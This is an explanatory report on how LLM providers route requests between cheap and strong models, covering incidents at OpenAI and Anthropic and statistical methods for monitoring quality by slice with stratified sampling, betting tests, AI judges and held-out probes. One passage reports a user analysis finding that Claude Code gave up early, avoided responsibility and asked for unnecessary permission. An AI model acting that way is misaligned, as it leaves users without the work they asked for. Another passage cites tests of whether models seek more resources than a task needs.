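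The router failed for part of GPT-5's launch day. In a post the next day, reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the failure of the "autoswitcher" had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router for the new model's poor reception. Altman also promised to change the "decision boundary", the point at which the router switches models, so that users would get the right model more often. This suggests OpenAI was dissatisfied with some of the router's choices even when it was working. *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (Axios, 2025) reports that he pledged more access to reasoning in the same round of posts.

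Altman did not say what share of requests was affected or how much quality fell. An outage also differs from a router learning to choose the cheap model, although the result may have been similar, since hard requests presumably went to the fast model.

Shortly after launch, Altman said that OpenAI's router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. For users as a whole, the router therefore sent more work to expensive models than users had chosen to send themselves, which is evidence against some users' suspicion that OpenAI was using it to save money.

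The Decoder also reported that OpenAI at first sharply reduced paying customers' quotas for reasoning requests. A subscriber who had relied on reasoning models for most of their work could have lost access without it showing in average use, which more than tripled. OpenAI later raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week.

### The withdrawal of automatic routing

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model released that day, though they could still select the reasoning model manually. OpenAI said it made the change to "maximize choice".

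The Decoder relays other reasons from *WIRED*. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told the magazine that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. Cost is another plausible reason, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats it as the main one, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

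People at OpenAI, not a learning rule, made this decision, but the outcome resembles that of a bandit that has settled on the cheapest model. Free users' requests now went to the fast model unless the users chose otherwise. Before the router existed, reasoning made up less than 1% of free use. If it fell back to that level, more than six-sevenths of the reasoning use that Altman reported would have disappeared.

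If the unnamed source is right, the deciding metric was daily active users, which does not measure answer quality. Someone who gets a quick wrong answer counts the same as someone who waits for a correct one. OpenAI's release notes give no figures for how answers to difficult questions changed. The removal also ended automatic forwarding of free users' conversations that showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better results on safety benchmarks.

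Paying users kept the router, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu as an option to switch models automatically. By October 2026, the subscription plan determined which model handled ordinary chats. Most paid plans used GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go used the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

Whether free users have lost quality depends on which models are compared. In August 2026, OpenAI made an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the free default. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised the lack of access to stronger reasoning models, and OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant. In OpenAI's internal test on finance, medicine and law, the share of answers with a factual error was about 62% lower for Luna than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those unverified figures are right, free users' answers improved,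 but Luna gave answers with a factual error about a fifth more often than Sol.

OpenAI has also reduced the amount of reasoning without changing the model. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI shortened the two lower thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February, so for 25 days users who chose that setting got less reasoning than intended. OpenAI did not say who noticed the mistake or how much it affected the answers.

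### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. One was a routing fault, though it didn't involve choosing a cheaper model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that from 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for longer inputs, up to a million tokens. At first, this affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

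Misrouting affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even if a constant 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were less evenly spread because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

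Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. If the fault lowered their success rate from 0.90 to 0.80, the overall average would fall by only 0.08 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were affected. Detecting that drop would take about 2.2 million graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it, by the sample-size formula given earlier. When 16% of requests were affected, about 5,900 from each period would be enough. Comparing answers from the two types of server directly would take about 200 from each, but someone would first have to suspect the servers.

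Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change. The other two faults, which began on 25 and 26 August, produced different symptoms and made the pattern harder to see.

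Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September and finished deploying the fix two weeks later. It promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The episode is therefore evidence that a company can miss a quality loss affecting a small share of requests, but not that cost optimisation causes such losses.

Monitoring can catch problems quickly when it measures the behaviour that changes. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of answers. It did so less than a week after the release, after automated monitoring detected an increase in "content flags", presumably warnings about possible breaches of OpenAI's rules.

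### Claude Code's lower default

Claude Code reads, edits and runs code for developers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", the setting that controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the change to long delays at high effort, which sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort produced "slightly lower intelligence" with much shorter delays on most tasks. It also made users' allowances last longer.

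Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less capable. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. On 7 April, the company reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". Two other problems complicated the picture:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models affected | Anthropic's checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results, much shorter delays on most tasks |
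| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No loss found in several weeks of testing |

Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its tests or when its staff used the product.

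Of the three, only the instruction to keep replies short has a published figure for the quality loss. It limited text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many tests could be chance, but that is less likely when it appears in both models.

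The best-known outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD. TechRadar reports that her analysis covered more than 6,800 coding sessions, with nearly 235,000 tool uses and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning. Incidents in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the analysis also found Claude had started reading fewer files before editing code, making more mistakes and needing more correction. Laurenzo linked these changes to shallower reasoning and called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

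Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of this. Posting on Hacker News as bcherny, he said that Anthropic had started hiding the text of the model's reasoning from users, and that this changed only the display. Less visible reasoning in the logs therefore did not prove that the model was reasoning less. But he also acknowledged that the default effort had been lowered, and hiding text cannot explain why the model read fewer files.

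Anthropic's later review confirmed that users had a real problem, but not every part of Laurenzo's explanation. The lower default fits her finding of a change in early March, but it cannot explain why the decline began in late February, as she believed it did. In early February, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. This resembles routing more closely than a fixed default does, but the review did not list it as a cause. Laurenzo also compared logs from different periods that appear to come from one company, so a change in the work itself could explain some of the difference.

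Other evidence was mixed. Nolan reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of two weeks of sloppy work, but he had set effort to the maximum, so his complaint is not evidence about the defaults. The idle-session fault might explain his experience. Some users cited falling benchmark scores. According to Techzine, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little where the tests overlapped.

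The most serious allegation was that Anthropic had weakened its models because it lacked computing power. Nolan reports outages and stricter limits at busy times, and an executive at OpenAI, a competitor, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity. Lowering the default effort does save computing power, but Anthropic denied weakening its models to cope with demand, and its review attributed the change to delays and token use.

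The lower default is the closest of these cases to the invented example. Anthropic chose a cheaper way of answering for every type of task after tests in which the overall loss looked small, and the loudest complaints came from people doing complex work. It differs in that a person chose the setting, the model stayed the same, and users of Claude Code could change the setting. It is reasonable to infer that the loss was concentrated on hard tasks, but Anthropic has not published results by difficulty, and nobody has publicly measured it.

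### Whose costs and whose quality?

A provider may have a reason to accept such a loss. Moslem and Kelleher's survey describes work by Mahmood (2025) on routing when the provider ranks models by running cost and the user ranks them by usefulness. When the two rankings differ, the best routing for the provider is not the one the user would choose.

The three-slice example shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose users pay a fixed monthly fee, and each request costs the provider 1 unit with the cheap model and 25 with the strong one. On hard reasoning, the cheap model succeeds 70% of the time and the strong one 80%. If users retry until they succeed, and each attempt has the same chance, the provider pays an average of 1.4 units per solved problem with the cheap model and 31 with the strong one. Retries would make the cheap model more expensive for the provider only if it succeeded less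 than 3.2% of the time. Meanwhile, users spend time on the failed attempts.

Losing customers could change the calculation. Sending a hard request to the strong model costs 24 units more and prevents a failure one time in ten, so it pays off only if each failure costs the provider more than 240 units in lost business. For safety-relevant requests, where the strong model's failure rate is 38 percentage points lower, the threshold is about 63 units. A failure loses business only if the user notices it, and a person who gets a confidently worded but wrong answer about a drug may not.

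The conflict is weaker when users value speed. If free users did leave because the reasoning model was slow, many of them may also have preferred the fast model. Users with hard questions might have ranked it last, but a count of active users would mainly reflect the majority's preference. Complaints can also change a provider's decision, as they did with Claude Code. Where customers pay by the token, a provider may earn more from the expensive model, which can give it an incentive to use that model more.

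### Why outsiders could hardly see it

There appears to be no public record of a bandit in a live product settling on the cheapest model with a measured loss of quality on rare requests. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because detecting it would take information that normally only the operator has.

An outsider would need the route share for each type of request over several weeks to show that a router had settled, but a ChatGPT user sees only their own conversations. The outsider would also need the router's objective to show that the cost weight was the cause, and OpenAI's announcement does not describe that objective. Showing a loss of quality would require the strong model's answers to the same requests, which an operator can collect through shadow runs.

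Frequent updates make comparisons over time unreliable. ChatGPT's main models changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and to GPT-5.2 in December, when free users also lost automatic routing. Anyone who compared free users' answers from before and after December would have measured the combined effect of both changes.

Testing a company's models directly, rather than through its consumer product, avoids some of these problems but can miss the fault entirely. Anthropic's three problems in 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not the company's API, which developers use to send requests straight to the models, so a benchmark run through the API that spring would not have detected them.

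## How is quality measured slice by slice?

Unlike outsiders, an operator has a log of which model answered each request. The operator can use it to calculate a slice's route share, the fraction of its requests that went to a given model, and compare it with earlier days without grading any answers.

### Route share

Suppose the router in the three-slice example sends routine requests to the cheap model and everything else to the strong one, so the strong model answers 5% of all requests. If the router starts sending safety-relevant requests to the cheap model too, the strong model's share of the safety slice falls from 100% to zero, but its share of all requests falls only to 4.5%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

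If the strong model normally answers 80% of the 500 daily safety requests, that share typically varies by chance by about 2 percentage points, so even a fall to 70% would be noticeable on the first day. The same shift lowers the slice's success rate by only 3.8 points. Detecting that drop would take about 1,100 graded answers from before the shift and as many from after it, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

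Rath (2026), in *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?*, simulated an online shop that handled each product with either a simple rule or an expensive language model. About 12% of products went to the language model, but that overall figure does not show which ones. The two most valuable categories made up 10.9% of products and received 67.7% of the spending. Under random routing, spending followed the number of products in each category. Traffic growth can also change the share of products sent down each route. In a simulated sales rush with a fixed daily budget, the proportion of high-value products that reached the language model fell from 70.1% to 16.2%.

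Route shares can also reveal overuse of the strong model. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that this fault does not lower quality scores, so only an audit of costs or traffic shares will find it.

Measuring quality by slice depends on knowing which requests belong to each slice. If an operator used Zhang and colleagues' detector to define the safety slice, its false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of request would fill the slice mostly with ordinary requests. Moving every safety-relevant request to the cheap model would then lower the strong model's share of the flagged requests only from about 7.1% to 4.4%.

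A slice can move to a cheaper model without harm. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a router with four tiers of models. Its developers retrained the cheaper models on the kinds of request that the router had been escalating. Over three rounds, the two cheapest tiers' share of requests rose from 68% to 81%, while average quality rose from 96.1% to 97.1% of what GPT-4-Turbo alone would have scored. That average covers six tasks weighted by volume, so it could hide a loss in one of them, but in the final system each task kept at least 96.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's score. However, when people compared customer-service replies, they preferred GPT-4-Turbo's in 27% of cases and the router's in 8%.

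Quality can also fall while route shares stay the same. Elbakoury and colleagues note that a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A router may also send a sensible share of a slice to the strong model but pick the wrong requests. In Rath's simulation, the router's estimate of difficulty correlated with true difficulty at 0.79 across all products, but the correlation was close to zero within each category because the estimate mostly reflected the product's category. The data were synthetic, but any operator with graded answers from each slice can run the same check on their router.

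### Grading a fixed number from each slice

In stratified sampling, the operator decides how many answers to grade from each slice, then picks that many at random from the slice. The table shows what the operator would learn from grading 900 answers in the three-slice example if the cheap model answered everything. The margins are 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| | True success rate | 900 drawn from all traffic | 300 from each slice | 600 routine, 150 from each of the others |
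|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.905 | ±2.0 (about 855 answers) | ±3.3 | ±2.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 0.70 | ±14 (about 40 answers) | ±5.2 | ±7.3 |
| Safety-relevant | 0.60 | Too few (4 or 5 answers) | ±5.5 | ±7.8 |
| All traffic | 0.894 | ±2.0 | ±3.2 | ±2.3 |

A uniform sample contains too few safety-relevant answers to be of much use for measuring the safety slice. If it contained five such answers and three succeeded, an exact 95% interval for the success rate would run from 15% to 95%. The sample also has a 17% chance of containing two or fewer. If an operator instead samples 300 answers from the slice before a change and 300 after it, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 0.98 to 0.93.

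To recover the overall average, the operator multiplies each slice's score by its share of traffic:

0.95 × 0.905 + 0.045 × 0.70 + 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.894

Pooling the 900 answers without these weights would give 0.735, because two-thirds of them come from slices that make up 5% of traffic. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting grievances in text, warns that a pooled score from an arbitrary mix of groups does not estimate any well-defined quantity.

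Grading the same number of answers from each slice makes the overall average less precise. Its margin of error grows from 2.0 to 3.2 points, about the same as from grading 360 uniformly drawn answers. Grading 600 routine answers and 150 from each of the other slices recovers most of the lost precision and still gives a usable figure for the safety slice.

The overall average stays valid even if the slice labels are poor. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups answers by a model's stated confidence, and explains that the confidence need not be accurate. The estimate is valid because the evaluator samples at random within each group and weights each group by its size. The score for an individual slice does depend on the label's accuracy, since it describes whatever requests the label picked out. For example, of 300 answers drawn from the requests flagged by Zhang and colleagues'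 detector, only about 8 would be safety-relevant.

Collecting enough requests from a rare slice also takes time. The example has 500 safety-relevant requests a day, so collecting 300 would take more than half a day. At the rate OpenAI estimates for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, an operator receiving 100,000 messages a day would need about six days to collect 300 such messages, if it could find them all.

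### Three ways to combine the slices

Operators often want one number for comparing router settings. They can use the traffic-weighted mean, which is the overall average used so far; the unweighted mean, which counts every slice equally; or the worst-slice score, which is the lowest score of any slice.

| Requests sent to the strong model | Traffic-weighted mean | Unweighted mean | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|
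| All | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.80 (hard reasoning) |
| None | 0.894 | 0.735 | 0.60 (safety) |
| Hard reasoning only | 0.899 | 0.768 | 0.60 (safety) |
| Hard reasoning and safety | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.80 (hard reasoning) |

As shown earlier, sending only hard reasoning to the strong model scores better on the traffic-weighted mean than sending it everything, even though it results in 190 more safety failures a day. Sending everything to the strong model scores better on the other two measures.

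The unweighted mean depends on how finely the operator divides the traffic. If the operator split routine requests into ten similar slices, safety would count for one-twelfth of the mean instead of one-third. Switching all requests to the cheap model would then lower the mean by 0.036 instead of 0.158.

The worst-slice score does not change when another slice declines, unless that slice becomes the new worst. Hard reasoning, the worst slice, starts at 0.80, so the safety slice could fall from 0.98 to just above 0.80, raising safety failures from 10 a day to nearly 100, without changing the score. Comparing each slice with its own earlier score avoids this problem and also works for slices that differ in difficulty.

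With many slices, the lowest score is low partly by chance. If 20 slices all had a true success rate of 0.90 and an operator graded 100 answers from each, the lowest score would average about 0.84. An operator should therefore grade a fresh sample from the worst slice before acting on its score.

### False alarms from many slices and many days

If an operator tests 20 slices every day at the usual 5% significance level and nothing is wrong, an average of one slice a day will raise a false alarm. If the tests are independent, 64% of days will have at least one. People who receive that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms.

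The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each is tested at a level of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that day at or below 5%. The stricter level requires a larger sample. To detect a fall in the safety slice from 0.98 to 0.90, an operator would need about 256 graded answers from before the change and 256 from after it, instead of about 135 from each period.

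This corrects for the number of slices but not the number of days. If each day has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 30-day month has a 79% chance of at least one. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, even when the model never changes.

A betting test remains valid however often the operator looks. Suppose the operator will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5% in the safety slice, and wants to detect a rise to around 20%. The running score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and each success by 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842. At a true failure rate of 5%, the average multiplier is

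0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

and at lower failure rates it is below 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse. A result called Ville's inequality establishes that a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the game lasts. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 thus has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

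With three slices, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 60. Four failures among the first twelve safety-relevant answers would take the score to 4⁴ × 0.842⁸, or about 65, and trigger the alarm. At the cheap model's failure rate of 40%, the score would typically pass 60 after about 10 answers. With 20 slices, the threshold would rise to 400, and the score would typically pass it after about 15 answers. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) also found that correcting for many groups delays such tests only modestly.

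The multipliers determine which losses the test can detect. If the failure rate rose only to 10%, the score above would tend to shrink, and the test could miss the change. With multipliers of 2 and 0.947, which are designed for a 10% failure rate, the test would detect the change after roughly 200 answers.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes averaging the running scores instead of raising the threshold. If one of three slices reaches 60, the average is at least 20, so an alarm on the average comes no later than one from the corrected tests. The operator still has to look at the individual scores to find the slice responsible.

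*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares a betting test with a rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores each time a new one arrives. When nothing had changed, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. The betting test did so in about 3% of runs on each.

Li also used betting tests to watch for a drop in quality that affected a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when an expensive AI judge graded 30% of the answers. In the main experiment, separate monitors for each topic correctly identified a drop in 41 of 60 runs on one dataset and 56 of 60 on the other. Li created these drops by selecting badly rated answers that a cheaper judge had rated highly.

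Betting tests can still fail on real data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors of this type raised an alarm in all 135 runs on streams of real forecasts, at every threshold tested. The guarantee holds only if the data meet the test's assumptions. In a router's traffic, ten answers in one conversation may all fail for the same reason, and counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would make the score grow too fast. Grading one answer per conversation would help. The paper recommends running the detector on data known to be clean and counting its alarms.

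### Slices nobody has labelled

An operator can monitor only the slices someone has thought of. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

In schema completion, an expert writes a more detailed list of categories and labels the test data with it. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but a radiologist's more detailed labels showed that it detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in one uncommon location. This technique misses any category that the expert leaves off the list.

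In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist noticed that a model for chest X-rays often missed collapsed lungs when the image did not show a chest drain, the tube used to treat them. The model's AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients under treatment. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. An auditor may overlook a pattern, especially if it appears in only a few cases.

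Algorithmic measurement groups similar cases with software and compares the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, a simple clustering method produced a high-error group in which 17% of images had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the same method barely separated the subsets the researchers already knew about.

More recent methods can find large gaps. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) grouped medical images without using diagnoses or patient records. On chest X-rays, it consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing the images by recorded attributes such as age and sex had not exposed these groups. They did not match any recorded attribute well, so an operator who found such a group might know that it was doing badly without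 knowing how to describe it. On photographs of skin lesions, one group of 738 images had an accuracy of 5%.

Results for language models are less encouraging. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether four automatic methods could recover failure patterns already known from labels on the questions. The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common, did best in five of seven test cases. A clustering method did best on mathematics but was among the worst on health. The known patterns also explained only some of the errors. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o failed at least a third of the time on one of 49 skills, and that skill accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

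Searching many possible slices creates the same false-alarm problem as monitoring them. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a procedure that looks for patterns in half of the data and reports only those that reappear in the other half with a gap of at least 10 percentage points. It also randomly shuffles the slice labels and measures the gaps again to judge how large a gap chance could produce.

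The procedure found a large pattern that the researchers had built into a test of looking up codes in tables. Questions needing three lookups had an error rate of 65%, compared with 7.5% for the others. When there was no real pattern, the procedure still reported a pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulated audits. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method for limiting the expected proportion of false findings, did so in only 1.4% to 1.6%.

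Missed patterns were far more common. When one group's true error rate was 5 to 15 percentage points higher, the procedure found the difference in fewer than 10% of simulations. Finding it in 80% of simulations took a gap of 36 to 47 points. The audits had only 115 to 160 questions, but each simulated slice covered half of them. A slice with 0.5% of the traffic would supply less than one question to an audit of that size.

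No method can find a failure that the evaluation data do not contain. *GH-ESD* (2025) acknowledges this limit for slice discovery in images. Methods are also hard to compare because, according to *HiBug2* (2025), there is no standard way to evaluate them and no list of true slices to check them against. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a person confirms whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice, and the software uses those answers to find more.

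A slice can also score well because current requests do not expose a weakness. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, tested image classifiers on photographs of waterbirds with their backgrounds replaced. Accuracy was 93.2% when the new background was also water and 40.6% when it was land, although the birds were the same. A router's safety slice could similarly score well until users ask their questions differently.

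### When the grader is an AI model

Grading hundreds of answers a day by hand is expensive, so operators usually rely on AI judges. A judge can agree well with people on average and still be unreliable on the slices that matter most. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human graders on 80% of answers. It missed 24% of the failures the graders identified, and the graders accepted 19% of the answers it marked as failures.

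Subtle errors are harder to grade. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) had two AI judges sort 600 answers by type of failure. The judges agreed on 90.3% of the answers in the "no failure" category but on only 7.7% of those where the model kept calculating unnecessarily after reaching the right answer. They never agreed on answers where one early mistake spread unnoticed through the reasoning. Two people using the same categories had agreed closely, so the categories were workable.

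*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A router makes safety harder to judge, because a judge that developers checked on one model's answers can be less reliable on another's (*A Coin Flip for Safety*, 2026).

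Judges can also be too strict. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, people and an AI judge labelled the same 500 answers. The judge marked 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe and passed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. When real failures are rare, most of the failures such a judge flags are false alarms. With these error rates, it would flag 15.4% of the strong model's answers in the example's safety slice as failures, when the true figure is 2%. For the cheap model, it would flag 47.6% instead of 40%. The gap between the models would shrink from 38 points to 32.

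A small human-graded sample can correct the judge. In prediction-powered inference, described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the judge grades a large sample and people also grade a smaller one. The corrected estimate is

judge's failure rate on the large sample − average of (judge's label − human label) on the small sample

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. For the cheap model, the average difference would be about 0.076, which brings the estimate from 0.476 back to 0.40.

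Suppose the judge grades 3,000 safety-relevant answers, about six days' worth, and people grade another 100 that the judge has also labelled. The corrected estimate has a margin of about ±5.9 percentage points. With the 100 human grades alone, the margin would be ±9.6 points, and people would have to grade about 260 answers to match the combined method.

For the strong model, the same correction with the same numbers of graded answers would widen the margin from roughly ±3 points with human grades alone to about ±6.8, because the judge's frequent false alarms add more noise than its extra grades remove. An operator should therefore calculate both margins before paying for a judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference can also do worse than human grades alone when there are very few human grades, and the paper's software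 requires at least 15.

The human grades have to come from the slice being measured. A random sample of 100 answers from all traffic would have only about a 40% chance of including a safety-relevant one, and a correction based mostly on routine requests could be wrong for other requests. The grades also have to be recent. The judge overstates the strong model's failure rate by 13.4 points, so an operator who kept using that correction after the router switched to the cheap model would estimate a failure rate of 34% instead of 40%.

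*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses people's grades to estimate the judge's two error rates separately. The corrected failure rate is then

(reported failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

For the cheap model, this is (0.476 − 0.137) / (1 − 0.137 − 0.016), which is again 0.40. The two error rates can stay the same when the failure rate changes, so this correction is more reliable after a switch of model, provided the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both models' answers.

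*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing human reviews unequally between slices saves the most when the LLM judge predicts people's ratings well in some slices and badly in others. If the judge is reliable on routine requests but unreliable in some rare slices, the operator can assign most of the human reviews to those rare slices.

The judge can change when its provider updates it, which could suddenly make every slice appear better or worse. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers and having the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Because the answers and human grades never change, any shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. Replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another raised most of the judge's scores slightly, by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed answers, and one regraded for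 every five new answers, the test detected this change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 fixed answers, and one regraded for every twenty new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

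## What can held-out test prompts catch?

Some slices get so few live requests that measuring the quality of their answers is slow. An operator can avoid the wait by writing its own test prompts, called held-out probes. Each probe is fixed and has a known standard for a good answer. The operator sends the probes through the live router on a schedule, grades the answers against the standard, and keeps the results out of the router's learning. By the earlier estimate, collecting 300 live messages with signs of suicidal thoughts takes about six days, but an operator could send 300 probes on the subject in an hour.

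*PRISM* (2026) describes a system for company chatbots that reruns all its tests on the deployed chatbot every day and treats any newly failed test as a sign of changed behaviour. In the three-slice example, a router that switched to the cheap model just after a daily run would cause about 190 extra safety failures before the next run.

### How many probes?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent test prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. If 100 test prompts all pass, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. If 300 all pass, the limit is about 1%.

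The strong model in the example would rarely get a perfect score on 300 probes. It fails 2% of the time, so it would typically fail six of them, which would put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3.9%.

Detecting a large fall takes far fewer probes. Suppose the operator already knows that the strong model succeeds 98% of the time, and raises an alarm if at least 2 of 15 probes fail, or at least 11 of 300. The table gives the chance of an alarm in a single run:

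| True success rate on safety requests | 15 probes | 300 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (no change) | 3.5% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Fifteen probes are enough to detect the fall in the example because the cheap model would fail about six of them. They would usually miss a fall to 0.95. An operator who runs them every day also needs a test that accounts for repeated checks, such as the betting test.

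These figures assume that each probe is a separate piece of evidence. Rewording a prompt adds less evidence than writing a new one, because a model that fails one version will often fail the others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions for each of two kinds of behaviour and had a model reword each question six ways. If all 180 versions for one behaviour passed, the upper bound would be 1.7% counting each version separately, but 9.5% counting only the 30 questions. Kaplan treats the question as the unit of evidence. Similarly, sending the same 15 prompts every day for 20 days produces 300 answers that show how the system handles those prompts but provide little evidence about others.

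Kaplan also measured how small a change such a set can detect. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. This noise was typically about 3 percentage points on questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needed. When Qwen gave the desired answer to about 95% of these questions, the 30 reworded questions could detect a fall of about 3 points. Llama gave the desired answer only about 63% of the time, so its answers varied more, and the smallest detectable fall was 8 to 11 points.

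A third set contained 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with no reworded versions. The smallest fall it could detect was 11 to 23 points. Detecting a 5-point fall would take roughly 170 to 760 such requests, so a few dozen can reveal only a large fall in safety.

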